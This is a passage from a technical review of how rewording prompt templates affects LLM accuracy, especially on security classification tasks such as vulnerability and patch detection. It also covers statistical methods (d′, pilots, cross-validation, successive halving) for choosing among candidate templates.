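Newer models show similar patterns. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), adding irrelevant statements to logic puzzles changed GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong on 14.8% of them and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its total score barely moved. Some of these changes could be run-to-run variation. Shuffling the statements in a puzzle changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.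 Some rewritten statements reversed a relation, such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B". This doesn't change the answer but may make the puzzle harder, so the drop may not come from wording alone.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models put a living being's protection first in difficult decisions, found that rewording the questions caused no statistically reliable shift in any of the four models tested. Two models checked each reworded question, and 262 of 285 passed. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which has models score robots' progress on a task, reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

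Chataigner and colleagues tested nine open models with five kinds of controlled rewording, including synonyms, formal style and a switch between active and passive voice. A model's average accuracy changed by at most 3.8% of its original value, but some effects on individual subjects were larger. For Gemma 3 12B, the strongest model, changing the voice lowered accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it on econometrics by 5.6%. The algebra test has only 100 questions, so the drop is at most a dozen answers, and it is one of the largest effects among 40 combinations of subject and rewording. Sampling error could therefore explain a good part of it.

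The evidence from medicine is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded 100 medical exam questions for five older models. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. But the study mostly scores how similar the responses are to a reference text, which is a poor measure of whether a diagnosis is right. It also replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope" as a supposed synonym.

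Faghih, Chataigner, Alkaeed and their colleagues reworded the questions, whereas the invented team keeps its scripts fixed and rewords the template around them. Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiment is closer to the team's situation. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and moved the instruction away from the text that the model had to classify. This lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two sets of short texts, news items and film reviews, but made little difference on longer reasoning questions.

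The worst results were probably partly failures to give a valid label. Mistral 7B fell from 88% to 43% on the film reviews, which have only two labels, so guessing would have done better. Even so, the invented team should test its version A on more scripts, since install scripts are often short. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between size and spread in ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the team can't assume that a larger model in that range is safer.

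Sadrieh tested whether some templates are consistently better than others. The test compares the gap between the best and worst templates' average scores over all cases with the gap between the best and worst template on each case, averaged over the cases. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were best on every case and another were always worst. In four small models that Sadrieh had trained in different ways, the first gap was on average 54% smaller than the second, so much of the variation came from particular combinations of template and case. The figure was 41% for the larger of two Qwen models and 66% for the smaller one.

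This explains why looking for one ideal wording may bring only limited gains. A template that corrects errors on three scripts can introduce errors on three others, and the average doesn't show this. It is unclear whether the same share holds for the strongest current models. Subasic and colleagues included GPT-5.1 in a small check, but they measured how well its grades agreed with GPT-4o's, not how much its own grades change between wordings.

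### Possible causes

One explanation is that models do better with formats they saw often in training. Sadrieh cites work by Sun and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions did worse on valid phrasings that were missing from their training. Good formats also transfer poorly between models. In three pairs of models that Sclar and colleagues compared, the two models agreed on which of two formats was better only 56 to 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement would be low if each model had its own familiar formats, but noise in the scores would have a similar effect.

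Sclar and colleagues also examined the numbers LLaMA-2-7B computes just before it answers. From these numbers, a simple program could correctly identify the prompt's format, out of ten, at least 98% of the time. Accuracy tended to vary more between formats when their numbers were easier to tell apart, with a correlation of about 0.4. These results don't show that familiarity with a format from training causes the errors.

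Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because training on many phrasings in Sadrieh's experiments raised accuracy but didn't reliably make the answers to individual cases more consistent. During training, different phrasings of a task often pushed the same internal setting of the model in opposite directions. Keeping only the pushes in the dominant direction nearly halved the variation per case in the two smallest models, with little loss of accuracy.

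Bias towards particular answers is a better-supported explanation, at least in older models. A model may be biased towards a label because the word is common or because most of the worked examples have that label. Sadrieh describes a method from 2021 that measures this bias by replacing the case with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and checking which label the model still tends to give. Accuracy varied less between formats when the researchers corrected for the bias, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because they removed the supposed cause.

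The same work found that models favour the label of the last worked example. In the invented team's template, the last example is a malicious script, which might push uncertain cases towards "malicious". The team can check this by swapping its two examples. The order of answer options can matter too. Alkaeed cites a study in which changing it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%.

Ambiguity may explain some of the remaining changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model might treat a short text far from its instruction as something to continue rather than classify, though they didn't test this. Subasic and colleagues found that grades for correctness and for support by the evidence were more consistent across wordings than grades for how interesting or good a reply was. This fits the idea that wording matters more when criteria are vague, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

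None of these explanations lets a template's writer predict which version will score best. Subasic and colleagues found almost no relation between how similar two prompts were in meaning and how well their grades agreed. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will work best. The writer can, however, check a template for ambiguity before running it. If two colleagues read the invented team's template and disagree about a script that sends a crash report, the template needs a clearer definition, whichever wording scores highest.

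## What rewording does on security tasks: better detection or a shifted threshold

A new wording can raise accuracy by helping the model tell attacks from harmless cases. It can also raise accuracy just by making the model more or less likely to answer "malicious", which trades missed attacks for false alarms or the reverse. A trade that works well on a development set that is half malicious can work very badly in a stream where attacks are rare, so a team needs to know whether the new wording improved detection or only shifted the threshold.

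### Separating the threshold from the discrimination

Suppose the model forms some impression of how suspicious each script is, and answers "malicious" if the impression is strong enough. The decision threshold is how much evidence the model needs before it answers "yes". Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the model tells positives from negatives whatever the threshold:

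d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is another name for recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the model flags. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If d′ is 0, the model flags harmless cases at the same rate as attacks. If d′ is 2, the model classifies 84% of a balanced set correctly at the best threshold.

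With template 4, the invented team's model flagged 22 of 25 malicious scripts (88%) and 6 of 25 benign ones (24%), so d′ is 1.17 − (−0.71) = 1.88. The team then adds the line "If in doubt, answer malicious", and the model flags 24 malicious scripts and 11 benign ones. Accuracy falls from 41 to 38 of 50, but d′ is almost unchanged at 1.90. The added line lowered the threshold for answering "malicious" while barely changing how well the model distinguishes malicious scripts from benign ones. A team that worries mostly about missed attacks might want to keep it.

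The definition of "benign" that the team added in template 3 had a different effect. The model caught two fewer attacks but raised seven fewer false alarms, and d′ rose from 1.04 to 1.55. With only 25 scripts of each kind, each d′ value has a standard error of about 0.4, so even this improvement is uncertain.

### Higher accuracy with worse discrimination

*Exploring the Influence of Prompts in LLMs for Security-Related Tasks* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, early 2024) tested prompts for three tasks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The model had to decide whether a code change was a security patch, whether a function contained a vulnerability, and whether a Linux kernel change was important enough for the kernel's stable versions. Each task had 2,000 cases, half of them positive.

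Each task had 63 templates, one for every combination of seven structures and nine kinds of content. The structures differed in their worked examples, with one having none, two having a single example (positive or negative), and four having a pair of examples in different combinations and orders. Five of the nine kinds of content were a plain question, a longer prompt written by ChatGPT, and three ways of giving the model a role, such as "an AI expert in patch analysis". The other four added an emotional appeal to the role: praise, a warning that a poor analysis would make it the worst analyst, the promise of a tip, or the threat of a fine.

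Bai and colleagues report that accuracy across templates ranged from 41.1 to 60.2% on security patches, from 22.9 to 53.55% on vulnerable functions (though their full results include a 54.1%) and from 40.5 to 53.65% on kernel changes. They counted one template as better than another if it led by more than twice the standard error, which they put at 0.2 percentage points. But they estimated this error by running templates three times on the same cases, so it covers only run-to-run variation. The choice of 2,000 cases adds a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points to each accuracy, more than five times as much. Many of the differences they count as real could therefore come from the choice of cases.

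The larger differences also need a closer look. The table shows four of the 63 templates for security patches. The false-positive rates, d′ and the last column are calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision.

| Template | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | d′ | Precision if 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no examples | 15.2% | 4.0% | 55.6% | 0.72 | 3.7% |
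| "Act as" role in the system prompt, two negative examples | 44.7% | 26.0% | 59.4% | 0.51 | 1.7% |
| Role and promised tip, two negative examples | 43.2% | 22.8% | 60.2% | 0.57 | 1.9% |
| Role and threatened fine, one positive example | 15.2% | 2.1% | 56.6% | 1.01 | 6.8% |

With the plain question, GPT-3.5 rarely called anything a security patch. The "act as" template made it flag far more cases, both security patches and others, and because half the cases were security patches, accuracy rose by almost four points. But d′, which measures how well the model tells the two apart, fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

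This drop in d′ is only about twice its standard error, and it depends on the formula's assumption that the model's internal scores for security patches and for other changes are equally spread out. If the scores for security patches were about a quarter more spread out, a shift in threshold alone could explain both results, with no change in how well the model discriminates. Either way, the higher accuracy is not a sign of better detection.

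The last template in the table does look like an improvement. It found as many security patches as the plain question, 152 of 1,000, and raised 21 false alarms instead of 40. That makes it better regardless of the base rate or how serious each kind of error is, and the comparison doesn't require d′. Yet its accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the plain question's, and someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the template that promises a tip.

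Choosing a prompt by accuracy works even less well when security patches are rare. Suppose a team screens 10,000 code changes, of which 100 are security patches, and the model makes errors at the same rates as before. With the plain question, it finds about 15 of the patches and raises 396 false alarms. With the "act as" template, it finds about 45 and raises 2,574. Precision is 3.7% with the plain question and 1.7% with the template. Accuracy is now higher with the plain question, at 95% compared with 74%. Each extra patch that the template finds comes with about 74 extra false alarms. This might be acceptable if a program could easily check the flagged changes, but probably not if a person had to read them.

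Bai and colleagues knew that their templates traded one kind of error for the other. For security patches, they recommend two negative examples to readers who want fewer misses and one positive example to those who want fewer false alarms. This is sensible advice about thresholds. However, their summary attributes the rise from the lowest accuracy to the highest to better model performance, when much of that range has another cause.

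### Scores below chance

The 22.9% accuracy comes from the vulnerable-function template that included a role, the threat of a fine and one negative example. Its recall was 0.072 and its precision 0.1049, which means about 72 true positives, 928 false negatives, 614 false positives and 386 true negatives. The model supposedly flagged 7% of the vulnerable functions and 61% of the harmless ones.

Random guessing would get about half of these cases right, give or take a point or two. A score of 22.9% is so far below that that the answers must be related to the true labels. Reversing every answer would give 77.1%, far more than any template in the study achieved. Bad wording can make a model guess, but it is hard to see how it could make GPT-3.5 recognise vulnerable functions unusually well and then give the opposite answer.

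A fault in the scoring is more likely. If the code had reversed the labels for this template, the true accuracy would be 77.1%, which is implausible when the best score for the other templates on the same task was 54.1%. Alternatively, the parser may have failed on many answers and counted each one as wrong, recording a miss for a vulnerable function and a false alarm for a harmless one. This would explain the result without requiring the model to be much better at the task than it was with the other templates. But Bai and colleagues don't describe how they handled unreadable answers, so we can't tell from their paper which fault occurred.

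A mismatch in the paper's printed prompts may help explain these results. In most of the role and emotion examples for patch detection, the system prompt asks about security patches, while the user's message asks about vulnerable functions and uses different labels. If the prompts used in the experiments had the same mismatch, the model may have answered with labels that the parser didn't expect. The mismatch could also be a copying error in the paper.

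Whatever the cause, the 31-point range for vulnerable functions is weak evidence about the effect of wording. With the plain question, accuracy on this task stayed between 50.05 and 53.55% across all seven structures. The lowest score on security patches, 41.1%, is also suspiciously far below chance. It came from the template that ChatGPT wrote, without worked examples. That template instructed the model to consider the timing of the release and discussions among developers, which a patch doesn't contain, and it may have led to long answers that were hard to parse. Without the ChatGPT-written templates, the range for security patches shrinks from 19 points to less than eight.

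When asked whether kernel changes belonged in a stable version, GPT-3.5 answered "yes" to nearly all of them. With the plain question and no examples, it accepted 95% of the changes that belonged and 98% of those that didn't. Its F1 was 65%, slightly below the 66.7% that a program that always answers "yes" would get on a balanced set, with 100% recall and 50% precision. The best of the 63 templates only matched that program's F1.

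### One question in ten wordings

Bai and colleagues mostly changed what they added to the question, while Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato, in *Beyond Prompting*, changed the question itself. They started with "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and wrote nine more versions with synonyms, different word forms, commands instead of questions and other rearrangements. They tested these prompts on GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model, using 154 Java methods, half of them vulnerable and half the repaired versions.

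Rewording changed F1 by up to ten points. A parsing error is less likely to explain this result, because a person read the answers. The two models gave 123,200 answers, with each prompt run ten times, and labelling them took 350 hours even with a tool that recognised repeated answers. A second reader checked 400 labels and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81).

But the scores were poor. When the models answered without reasoning first, F1 for the ten wordings was between about 0.60 and 0.67 for both models, and a program that labels every method vulnerable would score 0.67 on this set. Hinrichs and colleagues note that these prompts tended to produce the answer "vulnerable". When a model favors that answer, a wording that makes it give the answer slightly more often will raise F1 even if it detects nothing new.

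Some of the wordings could also shift a careful human reader's threshold. Such a reader would answer "yes" to "Could the code below be vulnerable?" in more cases than to "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?", and several of the commands ask for "potential" or "possible" vulnerabilities. Under the definition of prompt sensitivity, these versions don't quite ask for the same thing.

Hinrichs and colleagues then reversed the question, asking whether the code was free of vulnerabilities. If a model simply tends to agree, this should make it call more code safe. GPT-3.5 did worse with the reversed questions, and Llama 2 occasionally did better. It's hard to conclude much from this because some of the reversed versions are clumsy English, such as "Investigate the code below to be free from vulnerabilities."

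The rule for labelling answers also sets a threshold. The reader counted an answer as "vulnerable" if it said that the code might be vulnerable, and left answers without a clear verdict out of the scores. For practical use, Hinrichs and colleagues suggest treating ambiguous answers as "not vulnerable". A team can therefore shift the balance between missed attacks and false alarms by changing the parser instead of the template, and the effect is easier to predict than that of a new adjective in the prompt.

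### Examples that show the reasoning

A template can also improve detection while F1 hardly changes. In *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared a plain question with a template containing worked examples. Each example traced how outside input reaches a risky operation, such as a write to a fixed-size buffer, before giving the label. They tested the models on 103 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code that became public after the models' training data ended, using each function before and after its repair.

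The table shows three of their models. The false-positive rates and d′ again follow from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Template | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Plain question | 37.9% | 36.9% | 43.3% | 0.03 |
| | Examples with reasoning | 32.0% | 13.6% | 44.0% | 0.63 |
| Gemini Pro | Plain question | 16.5% | 20.4% | 24.1% | −0.15 |
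| | Examples with reasoning | 33.3% | 27.8% | 41.4% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain question | 2.9% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 0.17 |
| | Examples with reasoning | 33.0% | 22.3% | 42.5% | 0.32 |

The longer template improved detection most for Claude 3 Sonnet, even though Claude's F1 did not rise and the other two models' F1 scores rose by 17 and 37 points. With the plain question, Claude flagged repaired functions as often as vulnerable ones, so its answers were useless for telling the two apart. The longer template removed 24 of its 38 false alarms but added six misses. Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 mainly became more likely to answer "vulnerable", and they could still barely tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version.

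With about a hundred functions of each kind, every d′ in the table has a standard error of nearly 0.2 or more. Claude's improvement is a little over twice its standard error, and the changes for the other two models could be due to chance. The reasoning in the examples seems to have helped Claude, since the same examples with labels alone gave a d′ of only 0.21. A description of the reasoning steps without examples did no better than the plain question.

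The longer template looked much better on older vulnerabilities, raising Claude's F1 from 30.4% to 61.5% on a large set from two public collections. Nong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the older cases during training, and they treat the newer set as the fairer test.

Although this work appeared in 2026, the ten models in it date from 2023 and 2024. The strongest was GPT-4o.

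### Recent models that search whole programs

Newer studies tend to give a model a whole program and ask it to report any vulnerabilities it finds. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (June 2026), Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues tested six models this way, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The programs were four plugins for WordPress, a popular system for building websites, and each contained one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in.

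The study used five prompts. The shortest was little more than "Find vuln.", plus rules that forbade web searches and required a written report. Two "general" prompts asked for any vulnerability on a well-known list of common web flaws, one in a few sentences and the other with a detailed role and a four-step procedure. Two "specific" prompts were the same except that they named the type of vulnerability the plugin contained. Every model ran every prompt on every plugin three times, which produced 360 reports with more than 1,600 findings.

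Models found the known vulnerability more often with specific prompts than with general ones, while the detailed role and procedure made little difference. No prompt was best for every model. Claude, which found 63% of the vulnerabilities overall, did best with the two specific prompts. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, did best with the short general prompt and worst with the detailed specific one.

Neef and colleagues checked only whether each report contained the known vulnerability, so they give no false-positive rate, which is needed to calculate d′. However, for Claude and the Qwen models, the specific prompts led to fewer findings per report than the shortest prompt and the short general one. A lower threshold would have produced more findings. Claude also found the known vulnerability more often with the specific prompts, so at least for Claude, the narrower scope seems to have improved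 the search itself.

This advantage comes partly from naming the vulnerability type in the prompt, but someone searching a new plugin doesn't know which type it has. Neef and colleagues suggest repeating the specific prompt for each common type. That is reasonable, but false alarms would add up across the searches, and the study didn't test what the models report when the named type is absent. The sample is also small. Each combination of model and prompt had 12 runs, so one more success would raise the detection rate by about eight percentage points. At most nine of the 12 succeeded, because no model found the flaw in one of the plugins.

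*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) compared a plain prompt with a carefully engineered one on a production system whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. The plain prompt contained little more than the ground rules and a request to review source code for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added the role of "a world-class security researcher", definitions of severity levels, a table of about 27 types of vulnerability, a list of ways to bypass login checks, and instructions to look for existing protections before reporting a flaw. Each model searched about 150 files twice and then reviewed its own findings. The remaining findings went through a longer series of checks, including working demonstrations of the attack, to determine which were real.

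| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities, plain → engineered | Share of false or unconfirmed reports | Approximate number of such reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 → 86.5 | 10.0% → 6.5% | 9 → 6 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | 16 → 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | 5 → 28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 → 21 | 32.3% → 20.8% | 6 → 6 |

For three of the models, confirmed findings rose while false or unconfirmed reports fell or stayed level, so a lower threshold can't explain the gain. GLM-5.1, a mid-priced open model, found more than twice as many vulnerabilities but made about six times as many false or unconfirmed reports. Its threshold probably fell, although it may also have searched better. GPT-5.5's gain is too small to be sure of, because its two runs with the plain prompt differed widely, finding 88 and 72 vulnerabilities.

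The larger gains for Composer and GLM may not come from wording alone. Galea Curmi and Wilde took the figures for the engineered prompt from a separate experiment with 24 configurations, where a run cost about three times as much as with the plain prompt for Composer and five times as much for GLM. The length of the prompt doesn't seem to be the reason, because six other conditions added information about the code to the same engineered prompt, and all six cost much less for these two models. GLM also found only 32 to 42 vulnerabilities in those conditions, close to its result with the plain prompt. The runs may also have differed in other ways, such as how long the model kept searching. For GPT-5.5 and Gemma, costs were similar across the conditions with the engineered prompt, so their smaller gains are easier to credit to the prompt.

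### Which edits help

Narrowing the scope has the best recent support. It helped in Neef and colleagues' tests, and Galea Curmi and Wilde's engineered prompt specifies what counts as a vulnerability and which protections rule one out. A prompt for sorting install scripts could similarly define "malicious" and "benign" in a way that covers the cases the model gets wrong. Adding a definition can also shift the threshold, so it helps to check misses and false alarms separately afterward.

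Adding evidence can help if the model lacks a fact it needs for the decision. Nong and colleagues name missing context as one of the main causes of wrong answers, for example when a function calls another that the model can't see. But more information doesn't always help. Galea Curmi and Wilde added a map of which functions call which to their engineered prompt. On the production system, only Gemma, the smallest model, found more vulnerabilities than with the engineered prompt alone. On 21 C and C++ cases from other projects, all four models improved by one or two cases each. No model found more vulnerabilities with general project documents, such as the readme and configuration files, than with the engineered prompt alone. For an install script, the contents of a file that the script runs would probably help more than all of the package's documentation.

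A clear output format helps by letting the parser read answers it otherwise couldn't, as the team's request for a one-word answer did. The lack of such a format may explain the below-chance scores in Bai and colleagues' tables. Once the parser can read every answer, further work on the format helps little.

The effect of worked examples is harder to predict. Examples with reasoning improved Claude 3 Sonnet's discrimination, while examples without it often only moved GPT-3.5's threshold. Bai and colleagues tested the same positive and negative example in both orders, with nine contents on each of three tasks. Recall was higher in all 27 comparisons when the negative example came last. Earlier work had found the opposite in other models, a bias towards the last example's label, so the invented team can't assume that putting the malicious script last pushes the model towards "malicious".

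Adding roles, threats or rewards to a prompt is hardly worth the time. In Bai and colleagues' patch-detection tests without worked examples, no role or emotion template beat the plain question's accuracy of 55.6%. With two negative examples, a role raised accuracy from 57.95% to 59.45%, and a promised tip or threatened fine took it to 60.2%, but that further gain is smaller than the sampling error. On vulnerable functions, the best role or emotion template beat the plain question in four of the seven structures, but by more than a point in only one. Combining a role or emotional appeal with ChatGPT's prompt did better than either alone in only seven of 72 comparisons.

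Threats did best in the patch-detection template with one positive example. Adding the threat of a fine raised the number of patches found from 130 with the role alone to 152, with 21 false alarms in both cases. This result suggests better detection, but it is one favourable comparison among dozens, and the 22.9% result on vulnerable functions also came with this threat, though the cause is unclear.

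These direct tests of roles, threats and rewards all used GPT-3.5, and the evidence from recent models is indirect. Neef and colleagues' longer prompts included both a detailed role and a procedure, and the two together changed little. Galea Curmi and Wilde's engineered prompt opens with an admiring description of the model, but everything else in the prompt changed too, so the description may have contributed nothing. A role might work better or worse on a newer model. The invented team can test this on its own task by deleting "You are a security analyst" from template 4 and counting the misses and false alarms again, preferably on more than 50 scripts.

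## How one template is chosen from many candidates

The invented team must now select one of its 20 candidate templates. A selection procedure has four parts: the set of candidates, the score that ranks them, the cases used to compute the score, and the stopping rule that ends the search. The team ranks its 20 templates by accuracy on the 50 development scripts, and it probably stopped adding templates when it ran out of ideas.

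People rarely write these parts down, but changing any of them can change which template is chosen. If the team had decided to stop at the first template above 80%, it would have chosen template 4 and never written the remaining 16.

### How the score changes the winner

In *Exploring ChatGPT's Capabilities on Vulnerability Management*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested six templates on several security tasks. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether a bug report described a security problem. Three templates contained zero, one and four worked examples respectively. A fourth gave the model a role and general advice, such as to think step by step. A fifth added rules written by the researchers, for instance that memory leaks count as security bugs. The sixth used rules that the model itself had summarised from labelled examples.

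The table gives the published F1 scores. The other columns are calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with a set of about 1,000 reports, only 17 of which are security reports.

| Template | Security reports found (of 17) | False alarms (approximate) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6 | 22 | 27% | 96.7% |
| One example | 13 | 92 | 21% | 90.4% |
| Four examples | 15 | 56 | 34% | 94.2% |
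| Role and general advice | 5 | 14 | 28% | 97.4% |
| Researchers' rules | 12 | 9 | 63% | 98.6% |
| Model's own rules | 5 | 4 | 38% | 98.4% |

The template with the researchers' rules has the highest F1 and accuracy, the one with four examples has the highest recall, and the one with the model's own rules produces the fewest false alarms. Accuracy is again a poor guide, since a program that never flags anything would score 98.3%, higher than four of the six templates.

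Another option is recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The team decides how many false alarms it can handle and picks the template with the highest recall within that limit. If people can check 1% of the harmless reports, the template with the researchers' rules has the highest recall, at 12 of 17, but if they can check 6%, the one with four examples does, at 15. This score suits security work because it is based on the reviewers' time, which a team can usually estimate, and doesn't depend on how many positive cases the development set contains. The team should set the limit before it sees any results, so that it can't choose one that favours the template it already likes.

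### Choosing by eye and scoring every candidate

The simplest procedure is to run each template on a few cases, read the answers and keep the template whose answers look best. Liu and colleagues began similarly, running each template on 100 random training cases and revising it after reading the responses. Reading answers helps with revising a template, but it's a poor way to rank templates with similar accuracy, because a reader can't tell whether a template is right on 41 scripts or 39.

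A team can rank candidate templates by running each one on the same cases, with the same parser and scoring method, and choosing the one with the highest score. It breaks ties with a rule chosen in advance, such as preferring the template that missed fewer attacks. If the cases differed between templates, one might win because it got easier scripts.

The number of model calls is the number of candidates times the number of cases. For the invented team, this is 20 × 50 = 1,000 short calls, which cost little. In a larger example from *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024), running 205 prompts on 784 maths questions took 78 hours on a graphics processor, even with a small model.

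Scoring every candidate still doesn't guarantee that the best one is chosen. Suppose one template is right on 82% of all scripts and another on 78%. On 8% of scripts only the better template is right, and on 4% only the worse one is. In a test on 50 scripts, the worse template will score higher about 15% of the time, and the two will tie about 12% of the time. With 500 scripts, the worse one will score higher less than 1% of the time. With 20 candidates, there are more chances for a weaker template to score highest.

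### A small pilot before the full test

Liu and colleagues used a pilot to avoid running every template on all 70,346 test samples. They covered six tasks: summarising bug reports, identifying security-related bug reports, rating vulnerability severity, repairing vulnerable code, judging whether a patch is correct, and deciding whether a patch belongs in a program's stable version.

After revising the templates on the 100 training cases, the researchers drew a separate 10% of the training data for the pilot, with a limit of 1,000 samples for the largest tasks. Code repair had no training data, so they used seven vulnerabilities that other researchers had written by hand, with 50 answers for each. They ran all six templates on the pilot and used only the best-performing one in the full test.

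This design is sound because the pilot works as a validation set, separate from both the cases used to word the templates and the test cases. The results also show that a good template for one task is a poor guide to what will work for the next. Worked examples did best for summarising reports, the researchers' rules for finding security reports, repairing code and classifying stable patches, and the model's own rules for rating severity.

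Liu and colleagues saved money by choosing most of the templates on GPT-3.5 and running the full test on GPT-4, which was better but more expensive. This works only if the same template performs best on both models, which was not the case for one set of patches. None of the six templates had done well on that set, and the model responded that it couldn't judge a patch from a description alone. Liu and colleagues therefore added the code, and later tried the code without the description. The table gives F1 in the pilot.

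| Template | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own rules, description only | 44.1% | 31.3% |
| Description and code | 47.0% | 51.7% |
| Code only | 39.6% | 63.2% |

The template with only the code came last of these three on GPT-3.5 but first on GPT-4, by more than 11 points. Liu and colleagues found this because they ran the pilot on both models, and they used the code-only template in the full test, where its F1 was 58.3%. A team can write and debug templates on a cheap model, but it should run at least the best few on the model it will use.

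The two extra templates also changed the set of candidates after the first results were in. This was sensible, since the original six lacked information the model needed. But the search on this task continued until a template worked, while on other tasks it ended after six, so "the best of six" describes only some of the results.

### Cross-validation with very few labels

A team with only a handful of labelled cases can use cross-validation to make them serve both as worked examples and as a test for choosing the template. With five labelled cases, the team puts four into the prompt as worked examples and checks the model's answer on the fifth. It repeats this until each case has been left out once, then chooses the template with the best average score. If the templates use none of the labelled cases as examples, there is nothing to leave out, so cross-validation gives the same ranking as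 scoring every template on all five.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested how well this works on nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 prompts on average. To avoid ties, they scored each prompt by the probability the model assigned to the correct answers rather than by how many it got right.

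With five examples, cross-validation closed only 20 to 40% of the accuracy gap between the average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3, it picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. For most of the smaller models, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Across all models, there was a 27% chance that choosing a prompt this way lowered accuracy by about 13%. Raising the number of examples to 40 didn't clearly help in the models small enough to test with that many.

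These figures may be a little too pessimistic. Perez and colleagues chose the "best" prompt by its accuracy on held-out examples, apparently the same ones they then used to measure the gap, so part of its lead was probably luck that no procedure could have predicted. The percentages are also unlikely to be the same today, because the long-outdated models in the study continued text such as "The birthplace of Dante was", while current models follow written instructions.

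Later work with newer models has been more encouraging, but under easier conditions. Researchers have usually had more labelled cases, and their candidates have differed in content as well as phrasing. A program described below raised the test scores of two 2025 models by about 10 and 12 points after choosing prompts on a validation set. These results are consistent with those of Perez and colleagues, who tried to distinguish similar prompts with five examples. The invented team is between these cases, because its 50 scripts are probably enough to tell the first draft from template 4, but not to rank four rewordings of template 4.

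### Dropping weak candidates early

Scoring every template on every case wastes model calls on templates that are clearly bad. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as best-arm identification, a known problem from statistics. A gambler has a fixed number of pulls to find the best of several slot machines, called arms, whose payouts are unknown. Each template corresponds to a machine, and each pull to one answer from the model.

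One solution is successive halving, which Shi and colleagues call sequential halving. It divides the budget of calls into equal rounds, tests the remaining candidates equally in each round and then drops the worse half. Suppose the invented team allows 400 calls for its 20 templates. Halving 20 down to one takes five rounds, so each round gets 80 calls. The team keeps earlier answers and adds new scripts each time:

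| Round | Templates left | New scripts for each | Scripts so far | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 28 | 80 |
| 4 | 3 | 22 | 50 | 66 |

By the fourth round, the last three templates have run on all 50 scripts, so the team can pick the winner without a fifth round, having used 306 calls instead of 1,000. The risk of dropping a good template is greatest in the first round. A template that is right on 82% of scripts will get at least two of its first four wrong about 15% of the time, which might be enough to eliminate it. Shi and colleagues also test a method that has no rounds and considers dropping a template after every call.

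Zhou and colleagues use a rule that never drops a template for good. After each call, it gives every template an optimistic score:

optimistic score = average so far + √(a / number of cases so far)

The next call tests the template with the highest optimistic score on a case not yet used for that template. The constant a controls how much the rule favours templates with few results. If a is 1, a template that got 6 of 10 right has an optimistic score of 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92, and one that got 30 of 40 right has 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. The next call goes to the first template, despite its lower average, because it has been tested on fewer cases. When the budget runs out, the rule picks the template with the highest plain average.

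With this rule and a version that also predicts missing results from similar cases, Zhou and colleagues could use 5 to 15% of the usual calls to find the candidate that would have won if every candidate had run on every case. The method saves money, but it can't correct a wrong choice that the full set of cases would also have produced.

Finding the best candidate is also harder with prompts than with models. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty by adding up 1/gap² for all the losing candidates, where the gap is how far each is behind the winner. A candidate ten points behind (a gap of 0.1) adds 100, while a candidate one point behind adds 10,000. The total was about 107,000 for the 205 maths prompts and about 21,000 for 122 combinations of models and settings on the same kind of question. The larger number of prompts explains only a small part of this difference, so more of the prompts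 must have been close to the best.

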